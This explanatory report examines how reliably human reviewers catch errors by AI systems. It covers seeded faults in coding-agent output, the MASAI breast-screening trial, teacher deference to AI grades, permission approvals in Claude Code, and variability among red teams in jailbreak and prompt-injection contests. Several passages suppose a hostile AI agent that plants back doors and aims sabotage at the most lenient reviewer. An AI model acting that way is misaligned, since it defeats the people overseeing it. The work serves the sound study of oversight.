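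A company's risk can depend on a particular reviewer, so the reviewers' average performance may not be enough to assess it. One developer may be the only person who reviews changes to the payment system, or a hostile agent could learn who approves most readily and save its sabotage for her. The average would be enough if faults reached reviewers at random, because the weak and strong reviewers would balance out.

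Identifying that person is harder. With 20 seeded cases each, luck spreads out the developers' scores, so the 10th percentile of the scores would be 47%, lower than the true 51%. A developer who scored 50% would most likely have a true rate of about 56%. She would probably do better on the next test even if the company did nothing, so any retraining would look successful. The company can safely use a few months of scores to decide how much protection the system needs, but it should wait for more scores before judging an individual.

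### Two people with the same blind spot

Adding a second reviewer is the usual remedy, and it looks very effective on paper. If two people each miss 30% of faults independently, they jointly miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose both reviewers miss 50% of one half of the faults and 10% of the other half. Each still misses 30% overall, but together they miss:

½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.125 + 0.005 = 13%

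The extra 4 points are the variance in difficulty between cases (0.2² = 0.04), with the same spread as in the earlier trial example. If the first reviewer is at the 10th percentile, the second is average, and both find the same faults hard, the pair misses about 19%. If a hostile agent makes only the harder kind of fault, two average reviewers miss 25%.

Evidence from breast screening suggests that a second reader adds less than they would if the two readers' errors were independent. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading found about 5 per 1,000 in the paper's own trial, so if the same gain applied there, the second radiologist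 would have raised the number of cancers found by roughly a tenth. If two readers each missed 30% of cancers independently, together they would find 30% more than one reader alone. The actual gain could be smaller partly because the first reader misses few visible cancers. But when researchers looked back at mammograms from women who developed cancer before their next screening, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30%.

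In the Swedish region that Lång and colleagues studied, the second radiologist can also see the first one's decision, which may lead both to make the same mistake. The software company could hide the first developer's decision from the second and give the second a different task, such as writing her own tests. To find out whether this helps, the company has to give both developers some of the same seeded faults and count how many they both miss.

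### A trial inside a breast-screening service

Lång and colleagues' Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows how a working service can evaluate its reviewers on real cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two reading procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists had instructions to look at the unmarked image first.

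The trial randomized women's mammograms, not radiologists. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read, so a strong radiologist could raise the results of both. But the radiologists knew which group they were reading, and 16 colleagues at one unit are a small sample of reviewers, even though they read mammograms from over 100,000 women.

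The researchers also set a minimum detection rate in advance as a safety check. After 80,000 women had joined, they checked that AI-supported reading was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, so the trial continued. Only readers with more than two years' experience could read alone, which was a simple way to allow for weaker reviewers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

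| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The service found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost no extra false alarms. That's a very good result, and far more convincing than a laboratory test with the same radiologists would have been. The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and only narrowly did.

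In the table, the AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the two differences should have been much closer. Many of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding these early may save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment. In Gommers and colleagues' comparison of 80.5% with 73.8%, they count as a success for the AI group, although the control group probably had about as many that were never discovered.

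The result may also have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the last 26,000 or so. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more. The change could also be due to chance. But if the radiologists were learning, the average over the whole trial would understate how well they could do by the end. More trust could also do harm later. AJMC, a medical journal's news service, notes as limits that the trial covered only one screening round and that the AI's influence on radiologists could change over time.

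Other services shouldn't expect the same gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by 4%, and with a Korean study in which AI assisted a single radiologist and detection rose by 14%. The review averages the three results but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Swedish regions have started to adopt AI-supported reading, and each could randomly assign some of its patients during the rollout, as MASAI did.

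A software company could copy most of this design, but it would have trouble measuring the main outcome. An undetected cancer is usually found eventually, while a hidden back door may never be, especially if the AI wrote it to avoid detection. MASAI also took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result, and it used the same version of the AI throughout.

### Green's case against presuming that oversight works

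Governments often require a person to check an algorithm's decisions without asking for evidence that the person can do it. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement.

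Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling which is which. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work gives agencies and vendors an excuse to use algorithms they otherwise couldn't justify. When something goes wrong, they can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. A weak safeguard can therefore be worse than none, because without it the agency might never have adopted the algorithm.

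Green doubts that better-designed oversight would be enough, and would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, then put its case to the public before going ahead. Monitoring would continue afterwards.

MASAI partly answers the first flaw. The radiologists were told to recall every woman in the AI's highest-risk category unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. But they were experts who could examine the evidence themselves and later learned the outcome for the women they recalled. An official who has only a risk score and five minutes to decide has none of those advantages. MASAI counts against the claim that people can't oversee AI, but not against Green's demand for proof, because it is exactly the sort of evidence Green wants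 agencies to produce.

Another reply is that newer laws no longer presume that oversight works. The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, which will apply to the first high-risk systems from December 2027, requires that people be able to oversee them "effectively". This is an improvement, but Green's objection still applies if auditors rely on the checklists that Langer and colleagues consider ill-suited to this requirement.

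Some people would also keep a human in the process for reasons other than catching errors. *Better together* notes that many scholars see oversight as a way to protect human autonomy. A person refused a loan, for example, might reasonably want someone to hear her case even if doing so rarely changes the outcome. But the paper points out that the AI Act doesn't state this purpose. The Act's stated aim for oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who misses most faults does little to reduce those risks.

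The hardest problem for Green's proposal is that an agency can't study how its staff oversee an algorithm in daily use until they have started using it, and evidence from elsewhere may not transfer. The agency could start with a small share of cases, assigned at random as in MASAI, and expand only if the results were good. It could also publish a rule in advance for withdrawing the algorithm, for example if staff catch fewer than 60% of 240 consecutive seeded faults. The public could review that rule, but the agency would have to keep the seeded cases secret from the staff being tested.

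## How much the result depends on who reviews and what they review

If an agency promises to withdraw its algorithm when staff catch fewer than 60% of seeded faults, the outcome could depend on which faults it seeds and who is on duty. People who favour large trials see such differences as noise that averages out with enough reviewers. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought people differ too much for an average to be worth estimating. To judge between these views, we need to know how large the differences are and where they come from. Dissanayake and colleagues measured several of these differences at once, though in a small study.

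### Thirty-six programmers and six hidden faults

Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, silently faulty in another and visibly faulty in the third. Correct and silently faulty code both passed the automatic checks that came with the task. Visibly faulty code failed them, and a comment explained why. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

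Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | Silent fault | Caught and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
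| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) |

If the six faults were equally hard to find, differences this large would come up only about 2% of the time. The researchers had tried the tasks beforehand without noticing the problem, so a company can't rely on its own sense of which faults are typical. A company that seeded only the billing fault might report that its developers catch three-quarters of hidden bugs, while one that seeded only the class times fault might conclude that human review is useless.

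Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers also caught more of the silent faults. Beginners caught 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend across all 36 people was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the rates for beginners and advanced programmers are very rough because those groups had only six and seven people, compared with 23 in the intermediate group. The beginners caught two faults between them, and one more would have raised their rate to 25%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

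The study also allows a rough estimate of how much reviewers differ after accounting for luck. Of the 35 people who faced two silent faults, the paper's totals imply that six caught both, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither. If everyone had been equally good, the expected numbers would be about 5, 18 and 12. The small excess of people who caught both or neither corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in reviewers' true detection rates. A similar calculation for the tasks gives about 19 points. These figures are very close to the 15 and 20 points assumed for the software company, but partly by luck. With 35 pairs of results, the spread between people could be anything from zero to about 30 points, and six tasks are too few to estimate the spread between tasks precisely.

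### The second round and the task before

Participants caught 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The researchers had randomized which set of tasks came first, and the improvement remained significant after they adjusted for the difficulty of each task (p = 0.009). In each round, about 91% of participants did more than run the required checks, but they chose more useful checks in the second. The share who produced evidence that could expose the fault rose from 42% to 57%, and the share who recognized the fault rose from 31% to 54%.

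Some of this improvement may come from learning how to test an agent's code, and some from learning what to expect in the study. One participant, after failing a task in the first round, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Every participant got feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Developers at work rarely learn within an hour that a change they approved hid a bug, so 28% is the more realistic figure for a company that gives no feedback. The 51% is a better guide to what a short exercise with feedback might achieve. Testing more people in the same way would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which one applies at work.

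The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct piece of code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that one success undoes this. This would be an important carry-over effect, in which one test condition affects behaviour in the next. But the 50% comes from 12 people and the 9.1% from six, and the paper calls the result suggestive.

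Another reason for doubt is that participants who met the silent fault before the visible one caught about 39%, which isn't clearly lower than 50%. The 9.1% is odd because it's hard to see why a failure followed by a success would leave people so much worse at the job than no failure at all. The researchers allowed for differences between the tasks, but a group of six could easily contain several weak programmers.

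Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. They missed 43 silent faults, and for 34 of them (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the fault, and it barely fell after they saw their first-round results. A company therefore couldn't find its weak reviews by asking developers which ones they felt unsure about.

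Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. The 16 people who caught one silent fault and missed the other gave ratings that averaged 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. People who generally gave high ratings were no more thorough than people who gave low ones. Time was a stronger clue. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault.

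### Teachers and an AI's harsh grades

A much larger experiment varied only the apparent source of a grading error and whether it made the grade too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise each, with five answers already labelled correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. The rest saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposal to either a colleague or an AI. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

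When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' final grades averaged about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had made the proposal, and about 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds and where they worked, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The paper's headline figure, that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 22%, comes from this adjusted estimate. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

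When the proposal was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, which is not a significant difference. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.63 points smaller with the AI label to 0.41 larger, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as big as the one for harsh grades. The better evidence that the direction of the error matters is a direct comparison of the two effects, which differed significantly.

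The proposed grade was 3 points off, and the teachers could see which answers were correct. They still left a large part of the error in place, whether the label named a colleague or an AI. For anyone designing an oversight test, the error left under the colleague's label may be more worrying than the effect of the AI label.

The reason for the extra deference to AI is less certain than the effect. After grading, teachers rated the source of the proposal on qualities such as ability and fairness. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh grades, which Goulas and colleagues take to mean that strictness makes an AI seem competent. They call this evidence suggestive because the ratings came after the decision and something else could have influenced both. They also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI even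 when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

The paper's results for different groups of teachers need similar care, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. The AI label had a significant effect on teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology, but not on the corresponding comparison groups. The paper warns that some of the intervals overlap. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, still presents these results as a finding about who is most likely to defer.

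The evidence that the effect varies between reviewers is weak. For example, the effect was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, roughly the younger half of the sample, so an overall effect of 0.30 would imply about 0.14 for the older half. The overall estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, which means the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.20. The difference of 0.32 is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors, even in a study with over 1,300 people. Because each teacher graded only one exercise, the experiment also can't show whether someone who deferred to the AI once would do so again.

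Reviewers in other professions may defer less to an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Air traffic controllers have even rejected their own solutions when a computer appeared to be suggesting them. The findings on teachers and radiologists don't necessarily conflict, since the teacher study compared deference to an AI with deference to a colleague, while the radiologist study compared the weight people gave an AI with the weight its accuracy justified. But a deference rate measured on teachers can't safely be applied to radiologists or programmers.

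### Two readers of the same mammogram

Breast screening offers far more data on how much trained people differ when they look at the same thing. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, used records from English screening centres between 2012 and 2014, covering 401,682 women and 192 readers. Two readers independently judged each woman's mammogram. They agreed on whether to recall her for more tests 93.6% of the time at first screenings and 97.2% at later ones.

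These percentages make the readers seem more consistent than they are, because most mammograms are clearly normal. Of the 26,929 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers wanted to recall only 12,667, or 47%. The table separates the women who had cancer from those with no recorded cancer.

| | Both readers would recall her | Only one would | Neither would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 3,251 | 680 | 2,925 |
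| Women with no recorded cancer | 9,416 | 13,582 | 371,828 |

When at least one reader suspected cancer, the other agreed 83% of the time if the woman had cancer, but only 41% of the time if she had no recorded cancer. The choice of reader therefore mattered much more for false alarms than for detection. A software company that checked only whether its developers caught the same planted bugs could miss most of the disagreement between them.

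Whether a reader recalled a woman with cancer depended mainly on the case. Each reader would have recalled slightly over half of these women. If their decisions had been independent, both would have passed over about 23% of the cancers, but both passed over 43%. The actual figure is higher partly because Quinn and colleagues included cancers that doctors found before or at the next screening, some of which probably showed no sign on the earlier mammogram for any reader to find.

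The readers also had lasting habits. Quinn and colleagues grouped them by how often they recalled women during the first six months, then looked at the following six. Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. These cautious readers each seem to have recalled a different set of extra women rather than the same borderline cases.

A smaller study included two readers who, like the software company's first developer and her colleague, differed mainly in how readily they raised an alarm. In *Value of high‐resolution full‐field optical coherence tomography and dynamic cell imaging*, four specialists looked for cancer in biopsy images made with a new technique. The senior radiologist identified 85% of the cancers and raised a false alarm on 51% of the healthy samples. The junior radiologist identified 73% of the cancers and raised a false alarm on 30% of the healthy samples.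 These rates give sensitivities (d′) of 1.0 for the senior radiologist and 1.1 for the junior one, so the senior radiologist called more samples cancerous but was no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

Training seems to matter at the start of a career. In the pilot study *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years' experience found 72.2% of the cases, compared with 53.3% for trainees, though the intervals are wide (about 59% to 85% and 39% to 68%). Reading more cases didn't always go with better results. Radiologists who read 101 to 200 cases a week correctly cleared 58.8% of the normal images, compared with 74.6% for those who read 20 or fewer.

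### Red teams are just as uneven

The red teamers who invent faults for an oversight test are also a sample of people, and they differ from one another at least as much as reviewers do. Most of the evidence for this comes from exercises in which people attack an AI system directly.

An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic, an AI developer, had 324 crowdworkers try to make its language models produce harmful text. About 50 people, or 15% of the group, made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts. The researchers also estimated how effective each person was and found that some were much better than others. The pay may have contributed to the imbalance in attempts. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some produced large numbers of near-identical attempts.

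Even the number of attempts judged successful depended on who rated them. When other workers reviewed a sample of 1,000 attempts, agreement on how successful each had been was only 0.32, where 1 is full agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their comparisons between models, adjusting for the most prolific workers and for differences in workers' effectiveness, and the main results hardly changed. This supports using trials, at least to find out which of two systems is harder to break, because differences between attackers then largely cancel out, as differences between reviewers do in a paired trial. They don't cancel out in a test of whether a system can be broken at all.

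More recent exercises have also been uneven. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The paper notes that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The success rate per attempt stayed steady until the end, so a longer competition would presumably have found more successful attacks.

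*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks. Almost all active players solved the easiest task, but only 74 solved the last one, and 72 solved all 11. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last one. Only one of the other 93 did, although about half of them never tried it. This comparison is slightly circular because the last task counts towards the ten. If we group players only by the other ten tasks, 72 of the 123 who solved all ten also solved the last, compared with 2 of the remaining 94.

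If a company had recruited ten of those 94 players to test the last task, there is about an 80% chance that the group would have included neither of the two who solved it, and the company could have announced that nobody got through. With ten players drawn from the 123, the chance of nobody getting through is less than one in 10,000.

### When nobody succeeds

Organizers recruit red teams in very different ways. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Participants ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals, and had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some received a fixed payment, some competed for prizes, and some responded to an appeal to help make AI safer.

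The same organizers can produce different tests by recruiting different people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise in late 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. For a second exercise, held at a security conference, the organizers chose their team from the 30 highest scorers in the first. If participants in the open exercise failed to break a system, that would be some evidence of how it holds up with ordinary users, while the same result from the selected team would be better evidence of how it holds up against determined attackers, though only for the days they spent on it.

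Effective red-teamers needn't be security experts. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), researchers recruited 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped and asked them to draw out harmful behaviour from language models. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attempts, 52 of which (63%) succeeded. That success rate can't be compared directly with the 3.2% in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, because the targets and the definition of success were entirely different. But a company that saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge how hard AI systems are to break.

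Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about a safeguard against misuse, gives an unusually clear example of a run of failed attacks that came to an end. It describes two exercises. In the first, participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people tried over two months, and nobody succeeded.

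The participants were far from a random sample of the public. According to the technical paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 800 people applied, and the company invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. More than half of those invited never became active. From a survey, the researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

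Anthropic then opened a newer version of the system to anyone for a week, with eight questions instead of ten. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For the first five days, nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If the trial had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported a second perfect result.

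Chance alone could explain the difference between the two exercises. In the second, one of 339 people found a universal jailbreak. If each of the original 183 people had had the same chance, there would still be a 58% probability that none of them would find one. By the same calculation as for a reviewer with a perfect record, zero successes among 183 people shows only that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed under those conditions. The newer version may still have been weaker or the open crowd better, and the second exercise also gave people instant automatic feedback on their answers.

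The prizes were also a weaker incentive than they appear. In the open exercise, participants put in about 3,700 hours for one universal jailbreak, so a $15,000 prize works out to about $4 an hour. That might suit people who enjoy the challenge or expect to be much faster than average, but most skilled professionals could earn far more elsewhere. An attacker who stood to gain millions from breaking the system would have reason to keep going long after the participants had stopped.

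Anyone who reports that nobody succeeded should therefore say who tried, how many hours they spent, what they stood to gain, and how the organizers chose them. The same applies if the software company's red team fails to get a fault past its developers.

### What more reviewers would average out

A larger sample of similar people averages out some variation, such as luck on a particular case and ordinary differences in skill, but only if there are enough cases. The table applies the variance formula for trials to the rough spreads of 16 and 19 points from Dissanayake and colleagues' study, with two silent faults per person.

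| Participants | Different silent faults | Standard error of the detection rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 144 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 36 | 24 | 6.8 |
| 144 | 24 | 4.7 |

Writing 18 more faults for the original 36 programmers to review would improve the estimate more than recruiting 108 more programmers for the same six tasks. With only six faults, the standard error could never fall below about 7.6 points, however many programmers took part. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. The differences between reviewers look small enough to average out in a trial of reasonable size, but the differences between tasks can easily decide the result of a trial with few tasks.

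Adding more people wouldn't help either if they differ from the programmers a company employs. The overall rate of 39% comes from a group of mostly intermediate programmers. A company with 15 advanced and 5 intermediate developers could reweight the results and predict about 53%. But the advanced rate comes from seven people with two faults each, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The company would learn more by testing a few dozen programmers like its own than by adding hundreds of students to the original sample.

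Other differences require changing the test itself. To find out whether reviewers defer to an AI, the company needs errors in both directions, because Goulas and colleagues would have found no significant effect if they had used only lenient grades. To separate the effects of practice from those of feedback, it has to withhold feedback from some participants. It should also vary the order of faulty and sound items independently of who sees them.

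Red-teaming needs strong attackers rather than a representative sample, because one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. The company could use easier tasks to find them, much as Kennedy and colleagues' organizers picked from the top scorers. In Bozdemir and colleagues' contest, 59% of the players who solved the other ten tasks also solved the last one. Thirty players chosen at random from everyone else would have had a 54% chance of including anyone who solved it.

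## Whether a short test predicts a long shift

Programmers in the coding-agent study caught nearly twice as many silent faults in their second round as in their first. The software company's developers will go through hundreds of rounds, some at the end of a tiring day. An evaluator can try to keep fatigue and learning out of a trial by using short sessions, training everyone beforehand and balancing the order of the conditions. This makes the comparison between protocols fair. But the safeguard also has to work late in the day and after six months of use, and such a trial can't estimate how fatigue and learning will affect it.

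### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study its radar operators, who spent long periods watching for rare signals. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a clock hand tick for up to two hours and had to press a button when they noticed it jump two steps instead of one. It did so about 12 times in each half-hour, as Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* describes. At one tick a second, that is about one signal in 150 ticks.

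Detection dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, a decline that occurs as people keep watching for rare events. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement* and note that Mackworth could reduce or even eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

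These results favour designing shifts to remove fatigue. If breaks restore performance, the company could schedule enough of them and rely on a half-hour test. But that works only if developers' reviews get worse for the same reason as performance on clock-watching tasks, and psychologists still disagree about that reason.

### Why people miss more as time goes on

Two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory to long watches, both from 1963, reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal (a change of criterion), while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from the background (a loss of sensitivity). In the 1970s, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. If so, sensitivity should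 not fall in code review, where a single item can take twenty minutes. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including some with slow tasks.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such falls in sensitivity weren't real, and appeared because false alarms were so rare from the start that they couldn't fall any further. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe the same problem. To test this, Thomson's team had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were ordinary objects. The other group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, as often as they saw targets. When the researchers counted every word, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When they compared the targets with the lures alone, only the criterion changed. An oversight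 trial could copy this by including changes that look suspicious but are sound.

Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls. They also stress another explanation, that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. Suppose that by the afternoon the first developer accepts a quarter of all changes without reading them and judges the rest as well as before. Her detection rate falls from 80% to 60% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 7.5%. By the usual formulas, her sensitivity falls from 2.12 to 1.69 and her criterion rises from 0.22 to 0.59. She therefore looks both less able and more reluctant to flag a change, although neither is true of the changes she reads. When researchers reanalysed one large set of vigilance data with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses rather than for a fall in sensitivity.

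The company could look for lapses by seeding a few faults so obvious that anyone who read the change would reject it. A developer who misses those probably needs a break or a shorter queue. If she catches them but lets doubtful changes through, different instructions or incentives might be enough.

### Long sessions with AI agents

The double step in Mackworth's clock experiments was over in a moment, whereas a code change stays on the screen until the developer decides. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when signals persist. If he was right, the clock experiments are a poor guide to code review.

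People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one seem to get worse as a session goes on, though. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and, at some point in each session, saw a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

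The decline is less certain than the low overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it's unclear whether they missed the danger or were reluctant to refuse commands in general. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic was making a case for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands and now replaces most permission requests by default.

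Giving each tester several dangerous commands would show whether individuals get worse over time, but after the first one many would be watching for more. A cleaner design would give each person one command, at a position chosen randomly before the session, and have everyone work long enough to reach the latest possible position.

### One fault in a thousand

Half of the 200 changes in the software company's first test were faulty. At work, it might be one in a thousand.

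In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites this increase as a warning for cancer screening, since only about 115 in 100,000 Australian cases involve breast cancer.

Some reluctance to reject changes makes sense when faults are rare. In the half-faulty test, the first developer rejected 80 faulty changes and 10 sound ones, so nearly nine in ten of her rejections were right. With the same rates and one fault per 1,000 changes, she would reject about 125 sound changes for every fault she caught. Raising her criterion from 0.22 to 1.22 would reduce her false-alarm rate to about 1% and her detection rate to 44%, without changing her sensitivity. If she cared only about maximizing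 correct decisions, she would raise it further and catch between 1% and 2% of the faults.

Experts can also do better on a test than at work. Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, as a test. The researchers also slipped the same 100 into a hospital's normal work over many months. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the test and 30% of the same cancers at work, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Interruptions and workload probably differed too, so the rarity of cancer in normal work may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that wants to know how much a test overstates its staff's accuracy needs to measure the whole gap anyway, and the software company could use the same design.

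*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a stricter criterion for reporting one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

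The shift was also greater when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. The shift disappeared without feedback in some recent experiments, including one in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. Developers seldom find out whether an approval was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback could exaggerate the problem for them. Telling developers only about planted faults, as airports do with security screeners, might help by making faults seem more common than they are.

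Few of the pooled studies tested frequencies below 1%, so it is hard to predict what happens at 0.1%. In Caruso and colleagues' data, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the difference in frequency, measured in percentage points. If that continued, going from 3% faulty to 0.1% would hardly matter. But in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency. On that pattern, detection falls by about the same number of percentage points with every tenfold drop in frequency, so going from 3% to 0.1% would reduce it a lot.

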